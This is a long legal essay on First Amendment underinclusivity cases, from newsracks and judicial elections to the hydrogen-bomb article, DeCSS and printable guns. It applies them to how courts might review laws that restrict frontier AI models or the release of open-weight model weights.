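In most of these cases the government itself permitted much of the problem. Cincinnati left more than 95 percent of its newsracks in place, Gilbert allowed any number of larger signs, and brewers could advertise the strength of their beer in at least 32 states. The imbalance was smaller in the casino case, where tribal casinos took in only 18 percent of casino revenue by the mid-1990s, though their share was growing and Congress had also exempted other kinds of gambling. Florida's rule on accountants is an exception, because the state's problem was a lack of evidence.

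A court can learn little about the danger from AI models by counting them. A developer would naturally compare a frontier AI rule to Cincinnati's ban, since a law that regulates five companies' models while people can download thousands of others covers a smaller share of models than Cincinnati's ban did of newsracks. But one newsrack clutters a sidewalk about as much as another, while most downloadable models may be useless to someone trying to make a pathogen.

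*Coors* gives the government some support here. Limiting the label ban to malt liquor was one of several options the Court thought could reduce strength wars with less damage to speech. Malt liquor was about 3 percent of the beer market, roughly the same as the 62 newsracks' share of all newsracks in the city. The Court did not object to such narrow coverage, because brewers were allegedly competing on strength in that segment. So a law that covers a very small part of a market can still materially reduce the harm if the harm is concentrated there.

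Each newsrack also adds to the clutter on a sidewalk, so removing one reduces the clutter whatever happens to the rest. The danger from AI models doesn't add up this way, because the effect of restricting one model depends on what its users can do with the next best model.

Suppose 100 people try to make a dangerous pathogen, and 10 of them would succeed with the best frontier model. A rule then makes that model refuse, and all 100 switch to an open-weight model. If only two succeed with the open-weight model, the rule prevents eight of 10 successes, or 80 percent, even though it covers only one model. If nine succeed, the rule prevents only 10 percent. If all 10 succeed, it prevents none, which is less than Cincinnati's 3 or 4 percent.

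These figures are invented, and under *Edenfield* a government could not rely on them. It would need tests comparing how far similar people get with the regulated model, with the unregulated alternatives and with no AI. Such tests measure marginal risk, but a court would also want to know how many people would switch to the alternatives, because someone who has to download a model and learn to run it may give up.

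The results could also change quickly as open-weight models improve. In 1995, the Supreme Court judged the 1935 beer label law by the advertising rules in force at the time of the case. A court reviewing an AI rule would probably look at the models available at the time of the lawsuit, so a rule that prevented most of the harm when it passed could look ineffective two years later. A government could reduce this risk by reviewing its thresholds regularly.

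The minimum benefit a law must provide probably depends on what it is meant to prevent. In *Greater New Orleans*, Stevens repeated the requirement that a restriction's scope be "in proportion to the interest served". A court could therefore accept a smaller percentage reduction in harm from a rule meant to prevent mass deaths than from a rule about newsracks, if the government showed that the reduction was real.

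Cincinnati could have regulated every newsrack in the city, and Congress could have applied its advertising ban to tribal casinos, but no legislature can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has already downloaded it. If a government exempts a model because it can't be recalled, a court has less reason to suspect the government's motives. People can still use that model, though, so the government would still have to show that restricting other models does some good.

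## Williams-Yulee: a partial rule that survived

The town of Gilbert could not explain why a church's directional signs were worse than the larger signs it allowed. Seven weeks earlier, in Williams-Yulee, a case about judicial elections, the Supreme Court had accepted Florida's explanation for a rule that also covered only part of a problem.

Lanell Williams-Yulee, a lawyer, ran for a county court seat in the Tampa area in 2009. She mailed voters a letter that described her candidacy and asked for contributions of $25 to $500, and she posted it on her website. After she lost the primary, the Florida Bar filed a disciplinary complaint under Canon 7C(1), a state ethics rule that forbids candidates for elected judgeships from personally asking for campaign money. The Florida Supreme Court approved a public reprimand and made her pay $1,860 in costs.

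The rule allowed similar conduct. A candidate's campaign committee could ask the same voters for the same money, and the candidate could serve as its treasurer, find out who had given and send them thank-you notes. Yulee argued that a committee's requests damage public confidence in judges just as much as a candidate's personal ones.

In *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts applied strict scrutiny and found the rule narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, public confidence in judges' integrity. According to *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* (2017), a comment by Lindell in the *Yale Law Journal*, this was only the third time the Court had upheld a law under strict scrutiny in a free speech case.

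### Comparing the harm

A gap in a law's coverage is only a warning sign. Roberts wrote that a state can begin with its most pressing concerns and does not have to address a whole problem "in one fell swoop." One precedent he cited was the 1981 San Diego billboard case. The Supreme Court later explained in *Ladue* that most of the justices in that case agreed the city could ban commercial billboards for things sold elsewhere while allowing businesses to advertise on their own premises. The Court struck down the ordinance for other reasons.

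The Court asked whether any gap in Florida's rule affected the state's stated interest "in a comparable way," and Roberts did not think any did.

Chief Justice Roberts found that a candidate's own request creates a "categorically different and more severe risk" than a request from a campaign committee. He compared the candidate to a Girl Scout selling cookies outside a grocery store, who is harder to refuse than someone selling them for her. A lawyer who gets a letter from a candidate knows that the signer may one day decide the lawyer's cases. The public may also suspect that the candidate will remember who refused.

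Yulee argued that thank-you notes make bias more likely, because donors then know that the candidate knows who gave. "Maybe so," Roberts answered, but the candidate's request for money threatened the state's interest most directly. So conduct that a rule leaves unregulated can do some harm, but less than the conduct it bans.

The dissenters pointed out that the rule did not stop a candidate from asking a lawyer for a personal loan or football tickets. Roberts replied that Florida already treats a loan meant to influence an election as a campaign contribution, that nobody had shown that candidates regularly asked for such favors, and that states need not regulate problems that do not exist. A government could make the same reply about an obscure AI model that hardly anyone has the hardware to run, but not about an open-weight model that many people already use for help with biology.

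Because the test refers to the state's *stated* interest, a legislature can partly control the comparison. If its stated interest is keeping certain facts about viruses from the public, a search engine that finds those facts does about as much harm as a chatbot. If its interest is stopping novices from getting expert help with failed experiments, the search engine matters much less. But the legislature has to keep to one description. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*, Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent accused the majority of changing Florida's interest to suit each objection. In discussing personal requests, the majority worried that candidates would remember who gave, but it dropped that worry when it discussed thank-you notes.

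### What saved the rule

Several features of the ban helped Florida. It covered the requests most likely to undermine confidence in judges, and it applied to every judicial candidate, whatever their views and however they asked for money. It had no exceptions, and Roberts saw no sign of a hidden motive. An AI rule that covered every developer above a capability threshold could share most of these features, but one that exempted companies with government contracts would be harder to defend.

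Florida's ban had no exceptions because the Court defined the category as personal requests, which excluded requests by committees. Almost any law looks free of exceptions if a court defines its category narrowly enough, so the lack of exceptions supports the ban less than it seems to. Florida still needed a good reason for drawing the line where it did.

Roberts contrasted the ban with Ladue's sign ordinance, which he cited as a law "riddled with exceptions". He used the case loosely, because the justices had not based their decision on the exemptions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had written separately to say that the Court should have followed its usual practice and first decided whether the ordinance was content based.

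The two laws differ more clearly in what they still allowed their challengers to do. Margaret Gilleo wanted to protest a war from her own home. Ladue's exemptions did not allow that, and the Court thought leaflets and newspaper advertisements were poor substitutes. Yulee could still raise money through a committee, thank her donors, and write to voters as long as she did not ask them for money. Roberts credited Florida for respecting candidates' speech in this way, and said the Court would not punish a state for leaving open more ways to speak.

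If an AI rule let a developer give sensitive help to vetted scientists, that exception would resemble Florida's allowances. Leaving rival models unregulated helps the regulated developer less, because it still can't give the answer itself, even though users can get one from a rival.

### Burson and the 100-foot line

Roberts relied heavily on *Burson v. Freeman* (1992). Tennessee had banned campaigning within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place on election day. Mary Rebecca Freeman, the treasurer of a Nashville city council campaign, sued. The law was content based because it restricted campaigning but not commercial solicitation in the same area.

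In *Burson*, four justices found that a law against campaigning near polling places satisfied strict scrutiny because it protected voters from intimidation and elections from fraud. Scalia provided the fifth vote, but he thought strict scrutiny did not apply because the area around a polling place is not a traditional forum for debate. Three justices dissented. In *Williams-Yulee*, Roberts cited *Burson* as an example of a law that could leave out commercial and charitable solicitation without being fatally underinclusive.

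*Burson* also helps governments that must choose a number or act on a prediction. The four justices did not make Tennessee prove that 100 feet was exactly the right distance. They said legislatures may respond to potential problems in elections "with foresight", as long as the response is reasonable and does not significantly burden constitutional rights. A government could cite this passage to defend a computing-power threshold, or a rule meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened yet.

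It would have trouble with the rest of the reasoning, though. The justices in *Burson* relied on a long-standing consensus among all 50 states that polling places need some kind of restricted zone. Roberts likewise gave weight to the distinction that most states with elected judges draw between candidates and committees. Rules on frontier AI don't have a comparable history.

### The dissents

Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote that the majority had applied only "the appearance of strict scrutiny." Florida let Yulee receive contributions and only stopped her from asking for them, so it had to show that banning the requests would significantly improve trust in judges. He repeated his statement from *Brown* that the government bears the risk of uncertainty, and he found no evidence of any improvement. The American Bar Association had first advised against such requests in 1972,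 long after states began electing judges. Nine of the 39 states with judicial elections still allowed them, and nobody had suggested that people in those states trusted their judges less.

An AI developer might similarly argue that open-weight models had offered a dangerous capability for a year and no attack had followed. This argument would be weaker than Scalia's, because a year without a rare catastrophe is little evidence of how likely one is.

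Scalia also wrote that legislators may tackle a problem only at certain times or in certain places, but not only in certain messages. He cited a case in which Jacksonville had barred drive-in theaters from showing films with nudity, supposedly to avoid distracting drivers. The city lost because it had not shown that nude scenes distract drivers more than violent ones do. By the same reasoning, he argued, Florida could not forbid a candidate to say "please give my campaign $25" while allowing the candidate to say "please give me $25".

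This distinction might help a government defend an AI rule that bars certain answers from frontier models but not from other models, since such a rule selects by source and not by message. Scalia quoted an earlier opinion allowing a state to ban obscenity "only in certain media or markets." But obscenity is unprotected speech, and in *Brown* Scalia had faulted California for singling out one medium.

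In his dissent in *Williams-Yulee*, Justice Anthony Kennedy objected above all to restricting speech in an election, and he warned that the majority had written "a casebook guide to eviscerating strict scrutiny". He imagined two lawyers running for the same judgeship, one of them well known. The well-known lawyer's supporters quickly form a committee and raise money. The other lawyer has no such supporters and may not ask even a close friend for help. Kennedy would rather have let voters see who gave money and judge for themselves.

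His example shows that a rule can apply to everyone and still burden some speakers much more than others. Expensive safety tests could burden small AI developers in this way, which is one reason to exempt small developers.

Justice Samuel Alito called the rule "about as narrowly tailored as a burlap bag" because it covered even a newspaper advertisement and requests to people who would never have a case in the candidate's court. Roberts answered that narrow tailoring does not have to be perfect. He saw no workable way to separate a request to one donor from a request to two or ten. Alito's objection was overinclusiveness, which could also be raised against an AI rule that stopped a model from helping with ordinary virology homework.

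### How small a step can be

In *Underinclusivity and the First Amendment*, Calvert describes *Williams-Yulee* as recognizing a legislative right to "nibble" at problems. Legislators may take small steps, but if a step is too small to reduce the harm, a court can strike down the law for failing to advance its purpose. Calvert argues that the doctrine is still too subjective after *Williams-Yulee*.

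Two rulings from December 2025, discussed in Calvert's *Statutory Underinclusivity and Social Media Platforms* (2026), illustrate the danger of regulating only part of a problem. Both cases were brought by NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies. In *NetChoice v. Griffin*, a federal judge ruled against part of an Arkansas law that barred social media platforms from using algorithms to deliver content that might lead to suicide, eating disorders or drug abuse. Under that provision, YouTube could be liable for showing a clip of a series about suicide, while Netflix could show the series itself.

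In *NetChoice v. Murrill*, another federal judge considered a Louisiana law that required age checks and parental consent for minors on social media platforms with at least five million account holders. The judge found the law underinclusive, largely because minors could freely see the same content on a platform with 4,999,999 account holders, or on any website that is not mainly for social interaction. The judge permanently blocked the law. In its opening brief to the Fifth Circuit (2026), Louisiana asks what level of scrutiny such laws should face after *Paxton*.

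*Murrill* is a warning for AI statutes, which often rely on numerical thresholds. But every threshold leaves out cases just beyond it, and Tennessee's law survived even though campaigners could wait 101 feet from the door. The difference may be that a campaigner's distance affects how easily they can intimidate a voter, whereas the number of accounts on a platform has little to do with what one child sees there. A threshold based on computing power resembles Tennessee's if models trained with more computing power are more dangerous, while one based on a developer's revenue looks more like Louisiana's.

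Scholars complained about the Court's inconsistency long before *Williams-Yulee*. Lee, in *The First Amendment Doctrine of Underbreadth*, observed in 1993 that the Court sometimes struck down a law because it covered few speakers, even though its burdens were slight, and at other times let legislators choose which sources of a problem to regulate. Lee still thought suspicion of partial laws was healthy, partly because legislators may burden the weak and exempt the powerful. Many states, for example, taxed sales of magazines but not newspapers, perhaps because local newspapers had more influence with state legislators. A rule that burdens only the richest AI developers gives less reason to suspect that legislators spared the powerful.

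Lee also suggested that when judges criticize a law's tailoring, they may really be criticizing its goal. Lindell describes nearly the reverse in *Williams-Yulee*, where the justices cared so much about judicial integrity that they relaxed the tailoring requirement. If judges do behave this way, they would likely also give a government some leniency for a goal such as preventing mass deaths, though no court has announced such a rule.

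*Williams-Yulee* may be an anomaly, since judges have an interest in their profession's reputation. Two of the five justices in the majority also had reservations about strict scrutiny. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would not have applied it to rules for judicial elections, and Justice Stephen Breyer regarded the levels of scrutiny as guidelines rather than mechanical tests.

Lindell concludes that Williams-Yulee is "not quite the outlier" it seems, because Roberts wrote about partial laws in general terms. By early 2017, courts had cited it in cases about commercial solicitation, noise outside abortion clinics and doctors who ask patients about guns. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on it to uphold a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Lindell thinks this weakens strict scrutiny and would prefer courts to judge campaign finance rules by the flexible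 balancing test they already use for most other election rules. A government defending an AI rule would want courts to keep citing the case outside elections.

### Brown, Reed and the question of proof

*Williams-Yulee* is consistent with *Brown* and *Reed* on comparable harm. In *Brown*, California's own expert testified that television affected children about as much as video games did. In *Reed*, the town of Gilbert had not shown that directional signs were more dangerous than political or ideological ones. In *Williams-Yulee*, Florida explained why a candidate's personal request for money was worse than a committee's, and five justices accepted that explanation. Roberts and Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority in both *Williams-Yulee* and *Reed*, so they presumably saw no conflict between the two.

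The three cases are harder to reconcile on how much proof they require. California lost in *Brown* because its studies were ambiguous, but Florida won in *Williams-Yulee* without any studies. Roberts explained that public confidence does not lend itself to "proof by documentary record."

UC Davis School of Law's *The Significance of the Supreme Court's Williams-Yulee Decision Upholding Florida's Regulation*, a 2015 blog post that mostly approves of the result, finds a similar conflict with *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002). Minnesota barred judicial candidates from announcing their views on disputed issues but let the same people speak freely before they became candidates. Minnesota lost because it had not proved that campaign statements were "uniquely destructive of open-mindedness". Florida did not need similar proof about personal requests, because Roberts wrote that a state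 "may conclude" that the public sees them differently. The post attributes the change mainly to Roberts replacing Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who had voted against Minnesota.

The kind of harm may also explain why Florida needed so little evidence. Public confidence depends on how people see judges, and the justices evidently felt able to assess that themselves. They are less likely to trust their intuition about whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus, which researchers can at least partly test. A court would therefore probably ask for evidence, as the Supreme Court did in *Brown*.

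### Proving that frontier models are categorically worse

To benefit from *Williams-Yulee*, a government would have to show that frontier models pose a categorically more severe risk than open-weight models, foreign models and search engines. No court has said what evidence would be enough, so the requirements have to be inferred from these cases.

Florida's argument depended on who asked for the money, because the same request put more pressure on a donor when it came from a possible future judge. By contrast, a set of instructions for making a pathogen works equally well whichever model wrote it. The government would therefore have to show either that frontier models give help that people can't get elsewhere, or that many more people can get help from them than from other sources.

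A somewhat higher score on a biology test would probably not be enough, because a developer could reply that slightly weaker models still do comparable harm. It would be more convincing if volunteers without laboratory training could complete a long series of harmless but relevant laboratory tasks with a frontier model, but kept getting stuck with the best open-weight model or a search engine. Researchers would have to remove the open-weight model's safeguards first, since an attacker could do the same. If the rule requires safeguards on frontier models, researchers should also test the frontier model without safeguards, or they would understate what the rule prevents.

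If the government could show that an open-weight model gave equally dangerous answers but was much harder to use than a frontier chatbot, it could also argue that far more people would misuse the chatbot. That argument would fail if another company offered the open-weight model on an equally convenient website.

The statute's definition of a frontier model would also have to match the evidence. If the tests showed that only three models were especially dangerous but the threshold covered ten, the developers of the other seven could call the rule overinclusive. If the threshold missed another model that was just as dangerous, the developers of all ten could cite *Murrill*.

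The precedent a court follows determines how convincing this evidence must be. A serious dispute among experts could defeat a content-based rule under *Brown* and *White*, but under *Williams-Yulee* the government might win by showing that its conclusion was reasonable, even if some experts disagreed.

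## Information and code already in circulation

Florida could expect judicial candidates to stop asking for money once its rule took effect. Information is harder to control because people who already have it can keep passing it on. In several cases, newspapers, magazines and website operators have argued in court that it was pointless to punish or silence them because the material had already spread. Some won with this argument and others lost, and the courts applied quite different legal tests.

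### Names in the newspaper

In February 1978 someone shot and killed a 15-year-old student at a junior high school in St. Albans, West Virginia, and police soon arrested a 14-year-old classmate. State law made it a crime for a newspaper to print the name of a child in a juvenile case without a court's permission. Reporters from two Charleston newspapers learned the boy's name by asking witnesses, police and a prosecutor. The *Daily Mail* left the name out of its first article because of the law. But the *Gazette* printed it and at least three radio stations broadcast it, so the *Daily Mail* printed it too. A grand jury indicted both newspapers, but the radio stations had broken no law because the statute covered only newspapers.

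In *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers without a dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance only if doing so is necessary to further an interest "of the highest order". He did not think a young suspect's anonymity was important enough, and wrote that even if it were, the statute did not protect it, because radio stations had already announced the name.

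Justice William Rehnquist disagreed about the state's interest. He thought protecting young offenders' anonymity was an interest of the highest order and that withholding a name hardly interfered with the press. He still voted against the statute, solely because it left broadcasters free to name the same children.

West Virginia could have closed that gap by extending the law to radio and television, but that would not have helped in a case where the whole town already knew the name. The Court said more about information already public in a case from Jacksonville, Florida, where a woman reported that a stranger had robbed and sexually assaulted her. The sheriff's department put a report with her full name in its open pressroom. A trainee from *The Florida Star*, a weekly newspaper, copied the report, and the paper printed her name, violating its own policy. A state statute prohibited publishing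 a victim's name in any "instrument of mass communication". The woman, whom the courts call B.J.F., sued, and a jury awarded her $75,000 in compensation and $25,000 in punitive damages.

Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court set the award aside in *The Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). Justice Thurgood Marshall applied the *Daily Mail* standard and found three problems. The government had released the victim's name itself. The newspaper was automatically liable, even if everyone in the community already knew who she was. And the statute did not cover ordinary gossip, as B.J.F.'s lawyer had conceded when he said it would not reach "the backyard gossip who tells 50 people that don't have to know". Marshall thought a malicious neighbor could hurt a victim as much as a newspaper that named her to strangers. He rejected the defense that "partial prohibitions may effect partial relief".

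Marshall also wrote that punishing the press for repeating publicly available information is relatively unlikely to advance the state's interests. He allowed for exceptions but expected few.

B.J.F.'s experience suggests that there may be more exceptions than Marshall expected, because publishing a name can do a lot of damage even if it was already available. Before the article appeared, anyone who walked into the pressroom could see her name, but few people had reason to look. Afterwards her mother received calls from a man who threatened to rape B.J.F. again, and B.J.F. moved house and sought police protection. Justice Byron White described these consequences in dissent and would have let the award stand.

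Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result only because of the gap in coverage. He wrote that a law cannot be protecting an interest of the highest order if it leaves "appreciable damage" to that interest unprohibited. Protecting victims from rapists still at large would have been a reason to restrict only mass publication, but Scalia did not find that explanation credible because Florida's statute applied even after the police had caught the rapist.

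*Florida Star* creates a problem for a government whose reason for restricting frontier chatbots is that they reach more people than open-weight models do. Justice Marshall wrote that the mass scope of a disclosure is not an acceptable substitute for injury. The government could answer that he was discussing privacy, where a victim may suffer more when one coworker learns her name than when a thousand strangers do. But every additional person who learns to make a pathogen is another possible attacker, so the size of the audience is part of the injury. This answer is convincing only if those people could not easily have learned it elsewhere.

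### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive* magazine about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had not seen any classified documents. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details. Officials answered that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors decided to publish anyway, the government sued.

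In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin for a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional. To get a preliminary injunction, the government also had to show that it would probably win the case and would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. Judge Robert Warren found that it had met these requirements, as well as the test of "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm" to the country that two justices had proposed in the Pentagon Papers case.

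The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. Warren accepted that some of it was public, but the article contained concepts that he could not find elsewhere. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognizing which facts mattered, asking the right questions and guessing correctly where he had no answer. To show what a skilled person can infer, Warren mentioned that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

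Warren did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement by following the article, because making one takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He wrote that other countries might well get the bomb eventually, but that a delay could still matter a great deal.

This was in effect a finding about marginal risk. A model that collects scattered papers, discards the irrelevant ones and corrects a user's mistakes does some of what Morland did. A government could therefore cite Warren to argue that a synthesis can be dangerous even if most of its parts are public. But Warren also found that nobody else had published an equally accurate and complete account. If a rival's open-weight model can produce the same synthesis, the comparison with Morland's article helps the government much less.

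Experts gave Warren opposite opinions about the danger. He resolved the doubt in the government's favor because of what he called a "disparity of risk" between a mistake about press freedom, which a court could later correct, and a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court later made the government bear the risk of uncertainty, at least for a law about video games. Warren's reasoning is attractive if the danger is a pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle, had warned him that research on recombinant DNA might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

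In June the magazine returned to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin and argued that "the secret is out". Two government reports on the subject had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of these reports revealed the essential secret. Newspapers and magazines had also printed theories about how the bomb worked.

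Warren kept the injunction in place. Officials had removed the reports as soon as they discovered the error, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them. He ruled that a mistaken release did not put a document in the "public domain", citing an earlier decision that classified information becomes public only when officials disclose it. He found the press articles too vague and speculative to compare with Morland's.

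In September 1979, *The Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, that covered much of the same material as Morland's article. The government then asked the courts to end the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, so his opinions have little authority as precedent. The government's decision to drop the case set no legal precedent either, but it suggests that its lawyers saw little chance of defending the injunction once the article's substance was in print.

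According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report on the government's motion in the case, the government asked the judge to keep protecting documents it had filed under seal and called some of them more sensitive than the article. Similarly, the government could still have a strong interest in securing a newer, more capable AI model if someone leaked the weights of an older one.

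### Public instructions and criminal intent

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making information when the distributor intends or knows that someone will use it for a crime. Congress first asked for a study of how widely such information was available and whether the First Amendment would allow the ban.

The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) reported that anyone could easily find detailed instructions for making bombs. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Investigators had often found that people who planned attacks had such manuals. The information was therefore both dangerous and widely available, and an AI developer would say the same of some answers that a safety rule prohibits.

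The department's lawyers concluded that a general ban on publishing the information would almost certainly fail under *Florida Star*. They assumed that keeping bomb instructions from criminals was an interest of the highest order. But Congress would presumably not ban encyclopedias, government manuals or communication between explosives manufacturers. As long as those sources remained available, the lawyers did not see how a ban on other manuals could be narrowly tailored. They similarly read Warren's opinions as allowing the injunction against Morland's article, if at all, only because important parts of it were not yet public.

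They thought a ban based on intent was different. They wrote that an architecture professor may show students the blueprint of a bank, but someone who gives the same blueprint to a robber to help with a robbery is an accomplice once the robbery happens. It makes no difference that the blueprint came from a textbook or a newspaper. Accomplice law punishes people for joining in a crime, which they can do by handing over information that anyone could have found.

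Congress adopted Feinstein's proposal in 1999, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's (2013) introduction to an excerpt from *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information*. The law covers instructions for explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. It applies if the person sharing them intends them to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use them for one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

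The Justice Department was less certain about someone who publishes instructions in order to help criminals they will never meet. It thought the First Amendment allowed punishment, but that intent would be hard to prove. The families of three murder victims had already sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had bought and used. For the purposes of an early ruling, the publisher had admitted that it intended criminals to use the book. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit relied heavily on that admission when it let the lawsuit go ahead.

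A law of this kind largely avoids the objection that the same help is available elsewhere, but it would cover few of the cases that worry AI regulators. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for such help does not intend to help terrorists. It may not know about a particular terrorist either, since no employee reads most conversations, and courts have not settled whether a company knows what its software has processed. A legislature could instead require chatbots to refuse users who say they are planning an attack. This rule would be easier to defend than a ban on the information, but an attacker could get around it by lying.

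### DeCSS in New York

Cases about software are probably the closest analogy to a rule on releasing model weights, even though lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech at all. Weights, like programs, are useful mainly because a computer can run them, whereas a bomb manual is useless until a reader follows it.

Movie studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two people he had met online wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley posted it on the website of *2600*, the hacker magazine he published. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law that prohibits offering the public tools to bypass such protections. After a judge ordered Corley to take DeCSS down, he kept linking to other sites that offered it and encouraged people to make more copies available, which he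 called electronic civil disobedience.

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that the law was content neutral as applied to computer programs. He reasoned that Congress was concerned about what DeCSS did, rather than any ideas a programmer might express by writing it. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on posting the program. He set a stricter test for links, requiring the studios to show by clear and convincing evidence that whoever created the link knew the linked site offered an illegal tool and meant to spread that tool. Kaplan found that the studios had met this test against Corley and his company.

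Corley argued that an injunction would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this possibility had troubled him, but he rejected the argument for two related reasons. First, accepting it would reward defendants who, expecting an injunction, encouraged others to break the law and then cited those violations as proof that the injunction was useless. Second, an injunction addresses the harm the defendant threatens to do. A landowner can get an order against someone who is about to burn a pasture, Kaplan wrote, even if a wildfire is approaching and part of the pasture has already burned. Each day, Corley's popular website might give DeCSS to someone who did not have it. Kaplan made the injunction permanent, and a federal appeals court affirmed the decision in 2001.

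Kaplan's comparison works best if much of the pasture has not yet burned. He did not estimate how many people would get DeCSS from Corley who would otherwise have gone without it. He may not have needed to, since each additional user could copy more movies and add to the studios' losses. A pathogen attack is different, because one person determined enough to search for an alternative could cause most of the harm.

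Kaplan also faced a different procedural question. When he considered futility, he had already decided that the law was constitutional and that Corley had broken it, so he had only to choose a remedy. A developer who argues that a safety rule is unconstitutional because it achieves nothing is challenging the rule itself. A government that answered only with Kaplan's analogy of the burning pasture would be assuming that the rule is constitutional, which is what it has to prove.

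Elsewhere in the opinion, Kaplan compared two kinds of epidemic. If people fall ill from a poisoned well, officials can stop the outbreak by closing the well. If the disease passes from person to person, closing the original source does little. He thought DeCSS spread in the second way, since everyone who received it could send out perfect copies. He thought this justified restricting the program itself instead of waiting to sue people who copied movies.

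Model weights spread in the same way, since anyone who downloads them can share them. A government therefore has a strong argument for restricting weights before release and a much weaker one for removing them from a single website afterwards. Kaplan's epidemic comparison is somewhat at odds with his answer to the futility argument.

### DeCSS in California

Another plaintiff, the DVD Copy Control Association, sued over the same program in a California state court and eventually lost. The association licensed the encryption system to makers of DVD players. It argued that DeCSS contained its trade secrets, that the program's authors had obtained them improperly, and that website operators had reason to know this. One of those operators, Andrew Bunner, had read about DeCSS on a technology news site and then posted the program himself.

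The trial judge ordered Bunner to stop while the case continued. An appeals court called the order an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the California Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). The justices considered the order content neutral, so it could stand if it burdened no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. They held that it met this test, but only on the assumption that trade secret law supported the order. In a separate opinion, Justice Carlos Moreno agreed that the First Amendment does not always forbid such orders but stressed that appeals courts must review them independently.

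The justices sent the case back to the lower appeals court to check their assumption against the evidence. In *DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found that the evidence did not support it. A trade secret has to be secret, and DeCSS had probably revealed this one to everyone interested before the association went to court. The association therefore had not shown that it was likely to win or that it would suffer more harm without the order. Because the order protected no secret, it restricted Bunner's speech without good reason.

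DWW's *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful*, a law firm's summary, explains that the secret was lost because other people republished DeCSS quickly and widely, not because of the first posting alone. The judges said that a trade secret can survive an online posting that is obscure or brief enough. So someone who leaks a secret to a little-known forum can't necessarily claim that it is now public, although the same claim may succeed a few weeks later if enough people have copied the post.

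Bunner had distributed the same program as Corley, and both men could point to many other copies. The cases differed mainly in what the law protected. The New York studios owned movies, which were still worth protecting after people learned how to decrypt them, while the California association claimed a trade secret that was probably no longer secret by the time it sued.

### Printable guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files that let people make a plastic pistol with a 3D printer. The State Department told the company to remove the files because foreigners could download them, which the department considered an unlicensed export of weapons data. The company complied, but other websites had already copied the files.

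Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for an order that would let it post files while the case continued. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), two of three judges on a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused. They compared the harm each side would suffer from a wrong decision, without deciding whether the company's First Amendment claim was likely to succeed. The company might lose its right to speak for a time, but any new files it posted would stay online essentially forever, even if the government later won. The judges pointed out that the original pistol files were still available on foreign websites. They treated this as evidence that a release can't be reversed, and so as a reason to keep other files offline, though the company could have cited the same fact to show that the government had already failed.

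In 2018 the federal government settled the case and agreed to allow publication of the files. Washington and several other states then sued the State Department to block publication, fearing that people would print guns that metal detectors can't find and police can't trace. In *Washington v. U.S. Department of State* (2018), Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, issued a preliminary injunction. The states had to show that they were likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favored an injunction. Their claim concerned administrative law, not free speech. Lasnik thought they would probably prove that the department had changed its policy unlawfully, partly because it had not given Congress the required notice.

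The defendants said the files were already online, so the states would suffer no further harm. Lasnik answered that it was unclear how available the files were. A skilled person might find one in a remote part of the internet, he wrote, but this did not make it harmless for Defense Distributed to post the files on its own website. He assumed that the company had a First Amendment right to share them. But it could still mail or email the files to people in the United States, and he thought the danger to the states far outweighed the burden on the company.

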